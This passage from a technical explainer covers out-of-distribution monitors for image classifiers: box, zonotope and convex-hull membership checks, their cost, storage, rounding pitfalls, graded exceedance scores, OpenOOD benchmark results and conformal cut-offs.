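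The same approach works for a skewed box, a zonotope whose $d$ generators are linearly independent but need not be perpendicular. Any vector is then the centre plus a weighted sum of the generators, with exactly one possible set of weights. Multiplying the vector's offset from the centre by the inverse of the generator matrix gives these weights, and the vector is inside if they all lie between −1 and 1. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) uses an invertible matrix in a similar way to check quickly whether one shape contains another.

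### Zonotopes and convex hulls need a linear program

If a zonotope has more generators than the layer has neurons, many sets of weights lead to the same point. Finding one set with a weight above 1 doesn't prove that the point is outside, because another set might work. The monitor has to find the set whose largest weight is smallest:

$$\text{minimise } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{m}\epsilon_i g_i=v-c,\qquad -t\le\epsilon_i\le t .$$

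Checking whether a vector lies in a zonotope with $m$ generators in $d$ dimensions takes a linear program with $m+1$ variables, $d$ equations and $2m$ inequalities. The program writes the vector as the zonotope's center plus a weighted sum of the generators, and minimizes the largest absolute weight, $t$. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) explains that the vector lies in the zonotope exactly when the smallest $t$ is at most 1. The paper mainly studies whether one zonotope contains another, which is far harder to decide, but a monitor only has to check a single point.

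The zonotope around the four example vectors has centre (2, 2) and generators (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). A point is inside if it can be reached from the centre by adding the generators with weights between −1 and 1. The point (3.2, 2.6) is inside because the weights 0.9, 0.9 and −0.3 reach it, although the first generator alone would need a weight of 1.2. The point (4, 3) is outside because even the best weights are 1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, so the zonotope would have to grow by half in every direction to include it.

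One can also search for a direction in which the vector sticks out:

$$\text{maximise } y\cdot(v-c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{m}|g_i\cdot y|\le1 .$$

The sum measures how far the zonotope extends from its centre in the direction $y$, so a maximum above 1 means that the vector is outside the zonotope. The point (4, 3) is outside because, in the direction (2, −1), $2v_1-v_2$ is 5 at that point and at most 4 in the zonotope.

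This version has only $d$ variables, but writing the absolute values as linear constraints takes $2^m$ constraints, or about $4\times10^{50}$ for 168 generators. *Dense Subset Sum in Multi-Dimension* (2026) avoids listing them with the ellipsoid method, which tries one candidate direction at a time and computes the sum only for that candidate. For generators with integer entries up to $N$, the work grows like $d^3 m\log N$.

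For a convex hull around the stored vectors $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the monitor looks for weights that satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda_k w_k=v,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda_k=1,\qquad \lambda_k\ge0 .$$

The program has $n$ variables, $d+1$ equations and $n$ inequalities. For one MNIST digit with 6,000 training vectors in a layer of 40 neurons, that means 6,000 variables and 41 equations. The monitor has to solve a new program for every input.

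Kulmburg and colleagues note that interior-point methods, a standard way to solve linear programs, need on the order of $n^{3.5}$ operations for $n$ variables. Doubling the number of stored vectors therefore multiplies this bound by about 11, though practical solvers often need far fewer operations than the bound. *Spherical Triangle Algorithm* (2018) calls exact methods prohibitive when the number of vectors and the dimension are both large.

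Only the corners of the hull affect the result, so one can try to discard the other vectors beforehand. *Robust Vertex Enumeration for Convex Hulls in High Dimensions* (2018) shows that finding the corners first can reduce the total work. But *Computing the Approximate Convex Hull in High Dimensions* (2016) reports that the number of corners tends to increase greatly with the dimension.

Balestriero and colleagues measured how often new images fall outside the hull of the training vectors, which gives an estimate of how many vectors could be discarded. A training vector is a corner exactly when it lies outside the hull of all the others, so the share of training vectors that are corners should roughly equal the share of new images outside the hull. For MNIST, discarding the inner vectors would remove about 95% of the training vectors when each has 10 features, but only 14% when each has 30.

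### What approximate methods give up

*Optimal Approximate Polytope Membership* (2016) defines an approximate check as one that accepts every point inside the shape and rejects every point farther from it than $\varepsilon$ times its diameter. The check may accept or reject the points in between, so it can be wrong about points just outside the shape.

Some methods prepare a data structure so that each later check is fast, but most of them work well only in a few dimensions. According to *Approximate Polytope Membership Queries* (2016), exact checks take logarithmic time in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, exact structures of moderate size take at least about $n^{1-1/\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ time, where $d$ is the dimension and $n$ is the number of linear inequalities that describe the shape. With 40 neurons the exponent is 0.95, so a check is hardly faster than testing every inequality.

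A classic approximate method takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{(d-1)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons and $\varepsilon$ is the error tolerance. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 32,000 for 10 neurons and $3\times10^{19}$ for 40. *Algorithms for Deciding Membership in Polytopes of General Dimension* (2018) avoids this growth by turning the check into an approximate nearest-neighbour search, which succeeds only with a certain probability.

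The Triangle Algorithm, which Kalantari proposed in 2014, needs no preparation and works directly on the stored vectors. Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos (2021) describe it in *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem*:

1. Start at the stored vector closest to the new vector $v$.
2. Look for a stored vector that is at least as close to $v$ as to the current point. If there is none, $v$ is outside the hull.
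3. Otherwise, move along the straight line towards that stored vector and stop at the point closest to $v$.
4. If this point is within $\varepsilon R$ of $v$, where $R$ is the distance from $v$ to the farthest stored vector, accept. If not, return to step 2.

For the four example vectors and the new vector (3, 2), the algorithm starts at (2, 1). The stored vector (4, 4) is closer to (3, 2) than to (2, 1), so the algorithm moves towards it and stops at (2.77, 2.15). All four stored vectors are now closer to this point than to (3, 2). The line halfway between the two points therefore separates the whole hull from the new vector, so the new vector is outside.

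If the vector is inside the hull, the algorithm needs at most $48/\varepsilon^2$ steps, which is 4,800 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 480,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the vector is outside, the limit is $48R^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is its distance from the hull, so vectors just outside the hull can take longest to reject. Each step may compare distances for all stored vectors.

Apart from rounding errors, a rejection is always correct, but the algorithm may accept a vector slightly outside the hull. This does little harm in a monitor and may help, since an exact hull rejects too many ordinary inputs. The last point the algorithm computes also gives the distance to the hull to within a factor of two, without extra work.

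### Storing the shapes

A box stores $2d$ numbers, an octagon $2d^2$ and a rotated box $d^2+2d$. The table applies these counts to two cases. The first is a layer of 84 neurons with 70 clusters for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, following the square-root rule of Yahiaoui and colleagues. The second is a layer of 2,048 neurons with 36 clusters for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, which have about 1,300 images each. The memory figures assume four bytes per number.

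| What the monitor stores | One shape, 84 neurons | CIFAR-10 total | One shape, 2,048 neurons | ImageNet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 168 | 0.5 MB | 4,096 | 0.6 GB |
| Rotated boxes | 7,224 | 20 MB | 4.2 million | 600 GB |
| Octagons | 14,112 | 40 MB | 8.4 million | 1,200 GB |
| All training vectors | – | 17 MB | – | 10 GB |

The last row applies to a convex hull that keeps every vector. It also applies to nearest-neighbour detectors, which store the training vectors and measure how far a new vector is from the closest ones.

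An octagon takes as much memory as $2d$ training vectors, so it saves memory only for clusters with more than $2d$ vectors. With $d = 2{,}048$ neurons, that is 4,096 vectors, about three times as many as a whole ImageNet class has. A box saves memory as soon as a cluster has more than two vectors.

Boxes also need fewer operations than a nearest-neighbour search. In the CIFAR-10 case, checking the predicted class takes at most $70\times168=11{,}760$ comparisons, while searching that class's 5,000 training vectors takes 420,000 subtractions and as many multiplications. An index can shorten the search, but Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that it needs maintenance as the data change.

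### Updating and checking boxes

To add a new training vector to a box, one compares each value with the current bounds and replaces a bound if the value lies beyond it. If the new vector is (0.55, 0.5), the box $[0.3,0.52]\times[0.45,0.51]$ becomes $[0.3,0.55]\times[0.45,0.51]$. The update takes at most $2d$ comparisons and doesn't require the old training vectors.

Several computers can each build a box from part of the data. Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each neuron then gives exactly the box that all the data would have given. Octagons can be built and merged the same way. Adding a vector to a rotated box can change the principal components, and finding the bounds along the new directions requires the old vectors.

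Removing a vector is harder, even for a box. If the vector set one of the bounds, finding the new bound requires the remaining data. Clustering is another limit because k-means works on all the vectors together. Henzinger and colleagues suggest replacing k-means with an online algorithm, which assigns vectors to clusters as they arrive.

The comparisons are independent, so a processor can test many neurons and boxes at the same time. Testing in parallel makes some comparisons that stopping early would skip, but it will usually be faster on a graphics processor. Henzinger and colleagues mention parallel testing, though they tested the boxes one after another.

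Checking only the predicted class divides the work by the number of classes. In the ImageNet case, the monitor tests 36 boxes instead of 36,000. The monitor of Wu and colleagues also has boxes for misclassified training inputs, but it can skip them whenever the vector lies in none of the boxes for correctly classified inputs, because it then rejects the input anyway.

### Measured times

Henzinger and colleagues timed their monitor in 2019 on a laptop with a four-core 2.2 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. The last column is the checking time divided by the number of test images.

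| Dataset | Clustering | Creating the boxes | Checking all test images | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 158.8 s | 7.6 s | 2.1 s | 0.21 ms |
| Fashion-MNIST | 198.1 s | 14.3 s | 4.4 s | 0.44 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 168.1 s | 15.2 s | 5.6 s | 0.56 ms |
| Traffic signs | 6.1 s | 1.3 s | 9.2 s | 0.73 ms |

The comparisons probably account for little of the 0.21 ms. A 2.2 GHz processor core runs through about 460,000 clock cycles in that time, and checking a few boxes in four layers shouldn't need nearly that many. Better code would likely be much faster.

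On the same MNIST images, the on/off monitor of Cheng and colleagues took 17 seconds for one layer, while the boxes took 2 seconds for four layers. The on/off monitor stores its patterns as a logical formula. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to build the formula for a layer of 84 neurons, the laptop ran out of memory.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues built their 480 MNIST monitors in 2,473 seconds, or about 5 seconds each, on a Windows PC with a 2.8 GHz Intel i7-7600U processor and 8 GB of memory. Testing them all on 20,000 images took 85 seconds. The monitors covered four layers and twelve thresholds, so if each image went only to the monitors of its predicted class, there were 960,000 checks at about 0.09 ms each.

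Yahiaoui and colleagues (2026) give times for CIFAR-100 but don't name the hardware. Building the monitor took 60 seconds, almost all of it spent running the network and clustering. Creating the boxes took less than 0.1 seconds. At test time, running the network on the whole dataset took 4 seconds and scoring took 0.8, so the monitor added a fifth to the network's running time.

Their monitor counts every exceedance, so it does more work per box than a yes-or-no check, which can stop at the first. The 0.8 seconds covers only scoring against the predicted class. They also propose a score that combines all 100 classes, which needs about 2,200 boxes per image instead of 22, but they report no time for it.

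### When rounding rejects a training input

A box monitor may wrongly reject an input that was used to build its boxes, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Every bound of a box equals a value that some training input produced, so rounding a bound even slightly inward puts that input outside.

Suppose a monitor stores the box $[0.3,0.52]\times[0.45,0.51]$ in half precision, a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits, while the network's values keep more. Half precision rounds 0.51 down to 0.50977 and 0.3 up to 0.30005. The training vector (0.38, 0.51) is now above the upper bound for the second neuron, and (0.3, 0.45) is below the lower bound for the first, so the monitor rejects two of the four vectors that defined the box.

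In a wide layer with small clusters, rounding could leave most of the training images outside their own cluster's bounds. A cluster of 71 images in a layer of 84 neurons has 168 bounds, and rounding moves about half of them inwards. If each of these 84 bounds came from a random image in the cluster, about 70% of the images would have at least one value outside. The share is smaller after a ReLU, because many of the lower bounds are then exactly 0, which every format stores without error.

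Rounding affects new inputs much less, since their values rarely fall into the tiny gap between the exact bound and the rounded one. The exception occurs when a neuron has the same nonzero value throughout a cluster. Its interval then has no width, so if rounding moves the bound, the box rejects even inputs that produce exactly that value. Rotated boxes have this problem more often, because in directions where a small cluster is flat, the recorded range consists only of rounding errors.

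Using one format throughout doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a sum can depend slightly on the order in which the numbers are added, and that order may change with the hardware or with the number of images the network processes at once. Wu and colleagues count implementation errors among the three factors that decide whether such monitors succeed, because building and checking boxes "demand precise computation".

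The simplest precaution is to record the bounds with the same software, hardware and number format that will run the monitor. If the bounds have to change format, lower bounds should round down and upper bounds up. A small tolerance on every interval covers the remaining numerical differences. Running all the recorded training inputs through the finished monitor is also a useful test, since any rejection means the implementation has a fault.

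## Adding margins and graded scores

A plain box monitor gives the same result whether a neuron value is slightly past its bound or ten times too large. Raising τ or dropping a layer can reduce false alarms, but this requires building a new monitor, and the effect is hard to predict because a wide range of τ may give the same clusters. A margin around the boxes, or a score for how far outside them an input lies, lets the user trade false alarms against misses without changing the boxes.

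Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false alarm, which a yes/no verdict doesn't separate. If the feature vector lies just outside a box, the box is too tight and adding a margin helps. If it lies far outside, the network has processed the input in a way that never occurred in training, and the monitor needs more training data.

### Enlarging the boxes

The simplest margin stretches every interval of a box by the same factor about its midpoint. For a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r_j$, the smallest factor at which the box reaches a vector $v$ is

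$$\gamma(v)=\max_j \frac{|v_j-c_j|}{r_j}.$$

Vectors inside the box have a factor of at most 1. In the two-neuron example from the start, the box of class one is $[0.3,0.52]\times[0.45,0.51]$, with centre (0.41, 0.48) and half-widths 0.11 and 0.03. The vector (0.45, 0.525) is 0.04 from the centre on the first neuron and 0.045 on the second. Dividing by the half-widths gives 0.36 and 1.5. The larger ratio is the vector's factor, so the box has to be enlarged about its centre by a factor of 1.5. The enlarged box is $[0.245,0.575]\times[0.435,0.525]$, and the vector lies on its upper edge.

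Henzinger and colleagues describe the same factor geometrically. They draw a line from the centre to the vector and divide its length by the length of the part inside the box. Here the line is 0.0602 long and leaves the box after 0.0401, so the factor is again 1.5.

If a class has several boxes, the monitor takes the smallest factor, since one box is enough to accept the vector. If each layer has its own monitor, the combined factor is the largest over the layers, since every layer has to accept. One calculation per input then determines whether the input is accepted at any given margin.

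Henzinger and colleagues tried a range of margins on MNIST, with five digits known to the network and five unknown. They report that to avoid false alarms altogether, one should "increase the boxes by factor γ=0.09". This only makes sense if 0.09 is the added size, so that each interval becomes 9% longer and the factor is 1.09. By their definition, every vector outside a box has a factor above 1, and multiplying a box's size by 0.09 would shrink it. They describe their margin for the traffic signs in the same way, as an increase of 10%. The example box would grow to about $[0.29,0.53]\times[0.447,0.513]$, which still excludes (0.45, 0.525). The paper gives no number for how many more unknown digits the larger MNIST boxes accept, only a curve in a chart.

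Enlarging a box by a uniform factor leaves any interval of zero width unchanged, and ReLU neurons produce many such intervals. If a neuron was 0 for a whole cluster, a new value of 0.001 puts the vector outside the box however large the factor. Adding a fixed amount to each interval, such as a few percent of the neuron's range over the whole class, avoids this.

The same percentage margin also can't suit clusters of very different sizes. If a neuron's values are spread evenly over an interval, the range of $n$ of them is on average $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of the interval's length, so it has to grow by a factor of $(n+1)/(n-1)$ to match that length. The factor is 1.09 for 23 vectors and 1.0003 for 6,000. Real values usually have longer tails and need larger margins than this, but small clusters still need larger margins than big ones.

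### Measuring from the cluster's mean

Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, turned the box monitor into one that outputs a number. They keep the clusters and the half-widths of their boxes, but they measure from the mean $\mu$ of the cluster instead of the midpoint of the box:

$$d(v,G)=\max_j\frac{|v_j-\mu_j|}{r_j},\qquad d(v)=\min_{G} d(v,G),$$

where $G$ runs over the clusters of the predicted class. The monitor rejects the input if $d(v)$ is above the class's threshold, which starts at 1.

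The four training vectors of class one have the mean (0.4, 0.48), which is almost the midpoint, and (0.45, 0.525) again gets 1.5. But the training vector (0.52, 0.48) is 0.12 from the mean on the first neuron, where the half-width is 0.11, so its distance is 1.09 and a monitor with a threshold of 1 rejects it. This threshold describes a box of the original size centred on the mean, so the monitor is no longer guaranteed to accept its own training inputs.

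The shift can be large when the values are lopsided. Suppose a neuron ranges from 0 to 1 but is near 0.1 for most of the cluster. The mean is then about 0.1 and the half-width is 0.5, so every training vector with a value above about 0.6 exceeds the threshold. Lukina and colleagues chose the mean because it gives most vectors a small distance.

They compared this monitor with the yes/no boxes of 2019 and with a softmax threshold of 0.9. Each network started with about half of a dataset's classes. A labeller supplied the true class of every rejected input, and the network learned new classes from these labelled inputs. The table gives the precision of the warnings, averaged over five runs. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

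| Dataset | Distance | Yes/no boxes | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| EMNIST | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The distance beats the yes/no boxes by 0.10 to 0.21 on four datasets but does 0.03 worse on the traffic signs, where the softmax threshold does best.

The formula alone can't explain these gains, because with the threshold fixed at 1, the monitor is a yes/no box with a different centre. But the monitor raises a class's threshold when too many warnings for that class turn out to be wrong, and yes/no boxes have no threshold to raise. It also uses the layer's principal components instead of its neurons. On MNIST, Lukina and colleagues found that the moving threshold and the principal components each improved precision.

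Precision also doesn't count misses. On EMNIST, the distance monitor collected enough examples to learn 42 of the 47 classes, while the yes/no boxes collected enough for all 47. A monitor that warns less often finds fewer new classes, so some of the higher precision may have come with more misses.

*Into the unknown* (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of this work, adds a procedure that retrains the network so that the monitor detects more without reducing classification accuracy.

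### Counting exceedances and adding up their sizes

Both the enlargement factor and the distance from the mean depend on a single neuron, the one that is furthest out relative to its interval. A vector with one stray value in 40 can get the same score as a vector with 40 stray values. The two scores of Yahiaoui and colleagues take every neuron into account. Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the $i$-th monitored value for input $x$, and let $[L_{G,i},U_{G,i}]$ be its interval in the box of cluster $G$. The exceedance count for class $k$ is

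$$\mathrm{EC}(x,k)=\min_{G\in\mathcal{C}_k}\ \sum_i \mathbb{1}\big(\phi_i(x)\notin[L_{G,i},U_{G,i}]\big),$$

where $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the set of the class's clusters. The exceedance distance adds up how far the values lie outside:

$$\mathrm{ED}(x,k)=\min_{G\in\mathcal{C}_k}\ \sum_i \max\big(L_{G,i}-\phi_i(x),\ \phi_i(x)-U_{G,i},\ 0\big).$$

For the vector (0.45, 0.525) and the box of class one, the first value is inside its interval and the second exceeds its upper bound of 0.51 by 0.015, so the exceedance count is 1 and the exceedance distance is 0.015. The table adds three other vectors to show how the scores can disagree.

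| Vector | Enlargement factor | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.525) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.015 |
| (0.29, 0.52) | 1.33 | 2 | 0.02 |
| (0.41, 0.56) | 2.67 | 1 | 0.05 |
| (0.62, 0.48) | 1.91 | 1 | 0.10 |

The point (0.29, 0.52) is the strangest of the four by the count but the least strange by the enlargement factor, because it is only slightly outside the interval on each neuron. The enlargement factor ranks (0.41, 0.56) first because the second neuron has a narrow interval. The exceedance distance ranks (0.62, 0.48) first because it ignores interval width, which also means that zero-width intervals cause no problems.

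It also means that monitored values on a larger scale dominate the exceedance distance. In the convolutional version, the shares of active positions lie between 0 and 1. A typical channel minimum or maximum is only about 0.04, because it is one of 512 entries in a vector scaled to length 1. One exceedance among the shares can easily outweigh dozens among the other values. The count weights all exceedances equally, however small.

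A score of zero means that the vector lies in one of the class's boxes, so rejecting every score above zero reproduces the yes/no monitor exactly. With small clusters and wide layers, that cut-off would probably reject most ordinary images. The chance of an exceedance is up to $2/(n+1)$ per neuron for a cluster of $n$ vectors, so an ordinary CIFAR-10 image can have about 14 exceedances among the 512 neurons of the penultimate layer, even in the box of its own cluster of 71 images. For a CIFAR-100 cluster of 23 images, the figure is about 43. An image may have somewhat fewer in its best-fitting box, but most images would probably still have at least one. Yahiaoui and colleagues can use such small clusters only because they count exceedances instead of rejecting at the first one.

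### Averaging over the classes

Both scores use only the boxes of the predicted class, which is a gamble when the network is undecided between two. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore also propose a weighted average over all $K$ classes:

$$\mathrm{Agg}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\,\mathrm{AS}(x,k),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the softmax value for class $k$ and AS is either the exceedance count or the exceedance distance.

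In the two-neuron network, the vector (0.45, 0.525) gives the outputs 0.6 and 0.465, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47. One value lies outside the box for class one, so its count is 1. Both values lie outside the box for class two, $[0,0.04]\times[0.27,0.39]$, so its count is 2. The average count, weighted by the probabilities, is $0.53\times1+0.47\times2=1.47$. The exceedance distances are 0.015 for class one and 0.545 for class two, and their weighted average is 0.26, about 17 times the score for the predicted class alone.

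An input can now have a positive score even if it lies in a box of its predicted class. The vector (0.5, 0.51), which the yes/no monitor accepts, has an average count of 0.90 because the network's confidence is low. The average thus combines the boxes with the old softmax check, and some of its gains probably come from that check.

### Results on OpenOOD

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the four scores on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that fixes the networks and the sets of unfamiliar images so that results from different papers are comparable. Every detector works on a trained network without retraining it. The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a selection of 200 ImageNet classes), and a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, for the full ImageNet-1K.

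The far images for the CIFAR networks are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The near images are Tiny ImageNet and whichever CIFAR dataset the network didn't train on. For the ImageNet networks, the far images are textures, photographs of plants and animals, and a varied collection of web images, and the near images come from the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets.

The competing figures come from the original papers and OpenOOD's leaderboard. The strongest competitors are KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training vectors; RMDS, which measures the distance to class means; ViM, which combines the last layer's values with the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace of the training data; GEN, which works from the softmax values; and SCALE, which rescales the network's internal values. The tables give the AUROC in percent, and the last column has the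 best result among all the other detectors. Here are the far images:

| Known classes, network | Count | Distance | Average count | Average distance | Largest softmax | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.47 | 95.15 | 94.50 | 95.08 | 90.73 | 93.48 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.03 | 87.26 | 88.65 | 87.55 | 77.76 | 82.92 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-200 | 91.52 | 91.35 | 94.83 | 95.07 | 90.13 | 93.98 (SCALE) |
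| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 91.83 | 91.20 | 95.11 | 95.13 | 85.23 | 96.53 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 90.46 | 91.20 | 92.02 | 92.14 | 86.04 | 92.84 (ViM) |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | 90.76 | 91.29 | 92.98 | 93.03 | 86.30 | 93.20 (ViM) |

The box scores are the best on the first three rows, with their largest lead, almost 6 points, on CIFAR-100. On the full ImageNet they are 1.4 points behind SCALE with the ResNet-50, and behind ViM by less than that with the transformers.

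The averages over collections hide some weak results. When the unfamiliar images are scenes, the best box score reaches 81.65 on the CIFAR-100 network, compared with 83.40 for RMDS.

On near images the picture is less favourable for the ResNets and better for the transformers:

| Known classes, network | Count | Distance | Average count | Average distance | Largest softmax | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
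| CIFAR-10 | 90.67 | 90.70 | 90.74 | 90.76 | 88.03 | 90.64 (KNN) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.45 | 77.34 | 79.96 | 80.26 | 80.27 | 81.31 (GEN) |
| ImageNet-200 | 79.91 | 79.93 | 83.58 | 84.09 | 83.34 | 84.84 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 75.54 | 74.31 | 78.60 | 77.90 | 76.02 | 81.36 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 81.97 | 81.75 | 82.33 | 81.20 | 73.52 | 80.09 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-1K, Swin-T | 81.31 | 80.97 | 83.02 | 82.33 | 76.75 | 78.97 (GEN) |

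On CIFAR-10, the box scores tie with KNN. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K with a ResNet, the two scores that use only the predicted class do worse than the largest softmax value. Averaging over the classes adds 2 to 4 points, which brings the boxes level with softmax on CIFAR-100 and ahead of it on the other two. SCALE or GEN still beats the boxes.

With the transformers, the best box score leads by 2.2 points for ViT-B/16 and 4.1 for Swin-T. These margins are large for this benchmark, but the comparison leaves out SCALE, which has no published results for transformers. The best box score for Swin-T is still not a good detector, with an AUROC of 83.02 and an FPR95 of 60.1%.

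Yahiaoui and colleagues write that the exceedance distance is typically slightly stronger than the count when both use only the predicted class. But in the two tables, the distance does better in 5 of the 12 rows, two of them by 0.03 points or less. The count is easier to interpret and has no problem with scales, so it seems the better default. Averaging is worth the extra box checks when there are many classes. It adds 3 to 4 points for the ResNets on both ImageNet sets and almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

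The baselines include neither the original yes/no monitor nor the distance of Lukina and colleagues. The benchmark therefore shows how box scores compare with other families of detector, but not how much a graded score adds to the same boxes. That comparison would have been easy to make, because a yes/no monitor also has an AUROC. If ties count as half, it is the average of the share of familiar inputs the monitor accepts and the share of unfamiliar inputs it rejects. A monitor that accepts 98% of familiar inputs and rejects 70% of unfamiliar ones has an AUROC of 84%.

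### Setting the cut-off on held-out data

A score needs a cut-off before it can raise an alarm, and Yahiaoui and colleagues give no rule for choosing one. A standard statistical method, known as conformal prediction, chooses it from held-out inputs for any target false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

1. Collect $n$ inputs of the known classes that the network classifies correctly and that played no part in training the network or building the boxes.
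2. Compute their scores and sort them.
3. Take the $k$-th smallest score as the cut-off, with $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. At runtime, reject an input if its score is above the cut-off.

With 999 held-out scores and a target of 5%, $k=1{,}000\times0.95=950$, so the cut-off is the 950th smallest score.

The 999 held-out scores and the score of a new ordinary input make 1,000 scores, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them. It is above the 950th smallest held-out score only if it is one of the 50 highest, which has a chance of 50 in 1,000. Ties, which are common with exceedance counts, can only lower this chance, as long as the monitor accepts scores equal to the cut-off.

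The argument assumes that the held-out and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one fixed source, but fails when the held-out images come from sunny days and the new ones from rainy nights, or when the held-out inputs are 999 consecutive frames of one video, which are nearly copies of each other. The assumption covers only ordinary inputs, and the method gives no guarantee about missing unfamiliar ones because it doesn't use any.

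Training images can't replace the held-out ones. Every training image lies in a box and has an exceedance count of zero, so the cut-off would also be zero, which gives the yes/no monitor again. Building the boxes without some of the training images and setting the cut-off on those isn't enough either, because the network has already fitted them and may give them more typical feature vectors than it gives new images.

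The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets. For a particular set of 999 inputs, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points around 5%, so a rate of 4% or 6% would be normal. With 99 inputs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. With fewer than 19, the formula gives a rank higher than $n$, and no cut-off can meet the target.

Choosing 0.09 as the MNIST margin because it is the smallest without false alarms amounts to using the largest held-out score as the cut-off. The five known digits have roughly 5,000 test images, so a new image of one of them from the same source would cause a false alarm with a chance of about 1 in 5,000. But the margin depends on the single most unusual image in the test set, and another sample could easily have given 0.05 or 0.2.

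One cut-off for all classes controls only the overall false-alarm rate. A class with unusually varied images may have a rate of 20% while the others stay near 4%. Separate cut-offs fix this but require held-out data for each class, and 99 images per class would use 9,900 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images.

When each layer has its own cut-off, the false alarms add up. Four layers with a 5% false alarm rate each can reach 20% together. It is better to combine the layers into one score first, such as the largest enlargement factor, and set a single cut-off on that score.

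## What a verdict proves and how to test a monitor

A cut-off set using held-out data limits how often a monitor rejects ordinary inputs on average, but a user who gets a warning wants to know whether that particular prediction is wrong. Henzinger and colleagues prove two propositions that bear on this question.

### Two propositions

The first proposition is that the monitor always accepts an input that helped to build it, because the network predicts the same class as before and the input's feature vector lies in the box around its own cluster.

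The second proposition concerns a monitor whose boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them. Such a monitor accepts every correct prediction, so an input that it rejects doesn't belong to the predicted class. To see why, suppose the monitor rejects an input that the network classified correctly. The feature vector then lies outside all the boxes of its class, and adding it would enlarge one of them. That contradicts convergence, so the prediction must have been wrong. (The rejection doesn't reveal whether the input comes from an unknown class or from a different known one.)

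Nobody can observe convergence, because it is a claim about every input the class could produce. We can only observe that the latest inputs did not change the boxes. If 1,000 fresh inputs of a class all fall inside the boxes, the false-alarm rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The proposition requires a rate of exactly zero.

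Many neurons' bounds never stop widening as images are added. If a neuron's values come from a continuous distribution, the chance that the next value falls outside the range of the first $n$ is $2/(n+1)$, which shrinks but never reaches zero. Going from 1,000 images to 10,000, each neuron's range widens on about 4.6 of the 9,000 added images on average. After a ReLU, a neuron's lower bound can stop changing because no value falls below 0, but its upper bound usually can't.

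Henzinger and colleagues' argument that more training can only enlarge the boxes holds as long as the clusters stay fixed. Rerunning k-means on the larger dataset may split a cluster in two, and the monitor then rejects inputs it used to accept whose features fall between the two halves.

Convergence also doesn't show that a monitor is good. A box with no bounds on any neuron has converged from the start, but it never rejects anything, so it is only vacuously true that all its rejections are correct. The second proposition is useful only with evidence that the monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs.

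### Why an acceptance proves nothing

A box contains infinitely many vectors besides the few thousand used to build it, and it doesn't record where those lay. Even storing all of them wouldn't let a monitor distinguish every input, because a network for MNIST turns 784 pixel values into perhaps 40 neuron values. Many different images therefore share one feature vector, and a monitor that reads only those 40 values can't tell them apart.

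An acceptance is therefore evidence that an input is familiar only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs land outside the monitor's regions, which is an assumption about the network. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a second detector to catch unfamiliar inputs that land inside a box. They tried applying a softmax threshold to the inputs the boxes had accepted, and found no combination that was clearly better. They suspect this is because the softmax threshold is itself a kind of box. Combining the two may still be useful, since mixing softmax values into the box scores helped Yahiaoui and colleagues on ImageNet.

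### How much data one box needs

The ceiling on false alarms from the comparison of shapes also follows from a leave-one-out argument. Of $n$ recorded vectors and one new one, a vector falls outside the box around the others only if it alone held one of the $2d$ bounds, so the average false-alarm rate of a single box is at most

$$\frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

Keeping the rate at or below 5% with 40 neurons requires 1,599 vectors. If the neurons are independent, the true rate would be 4.9%, so the bound is nearly exact in that case.

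This is an average over all the training sets one might have drawn, and an unlucky set can do worse. A stricter bound limits the false-alarm rate to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It is a standard first example in courses on learning theory, and the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) work it out for a rectangle in the plane. The argument for $d$ neurons has four steps:

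1. At each end of each neuron's range, mark off a strip of extreme values with probability $\varepsilon/2d$. The $2d$ strips together have a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.
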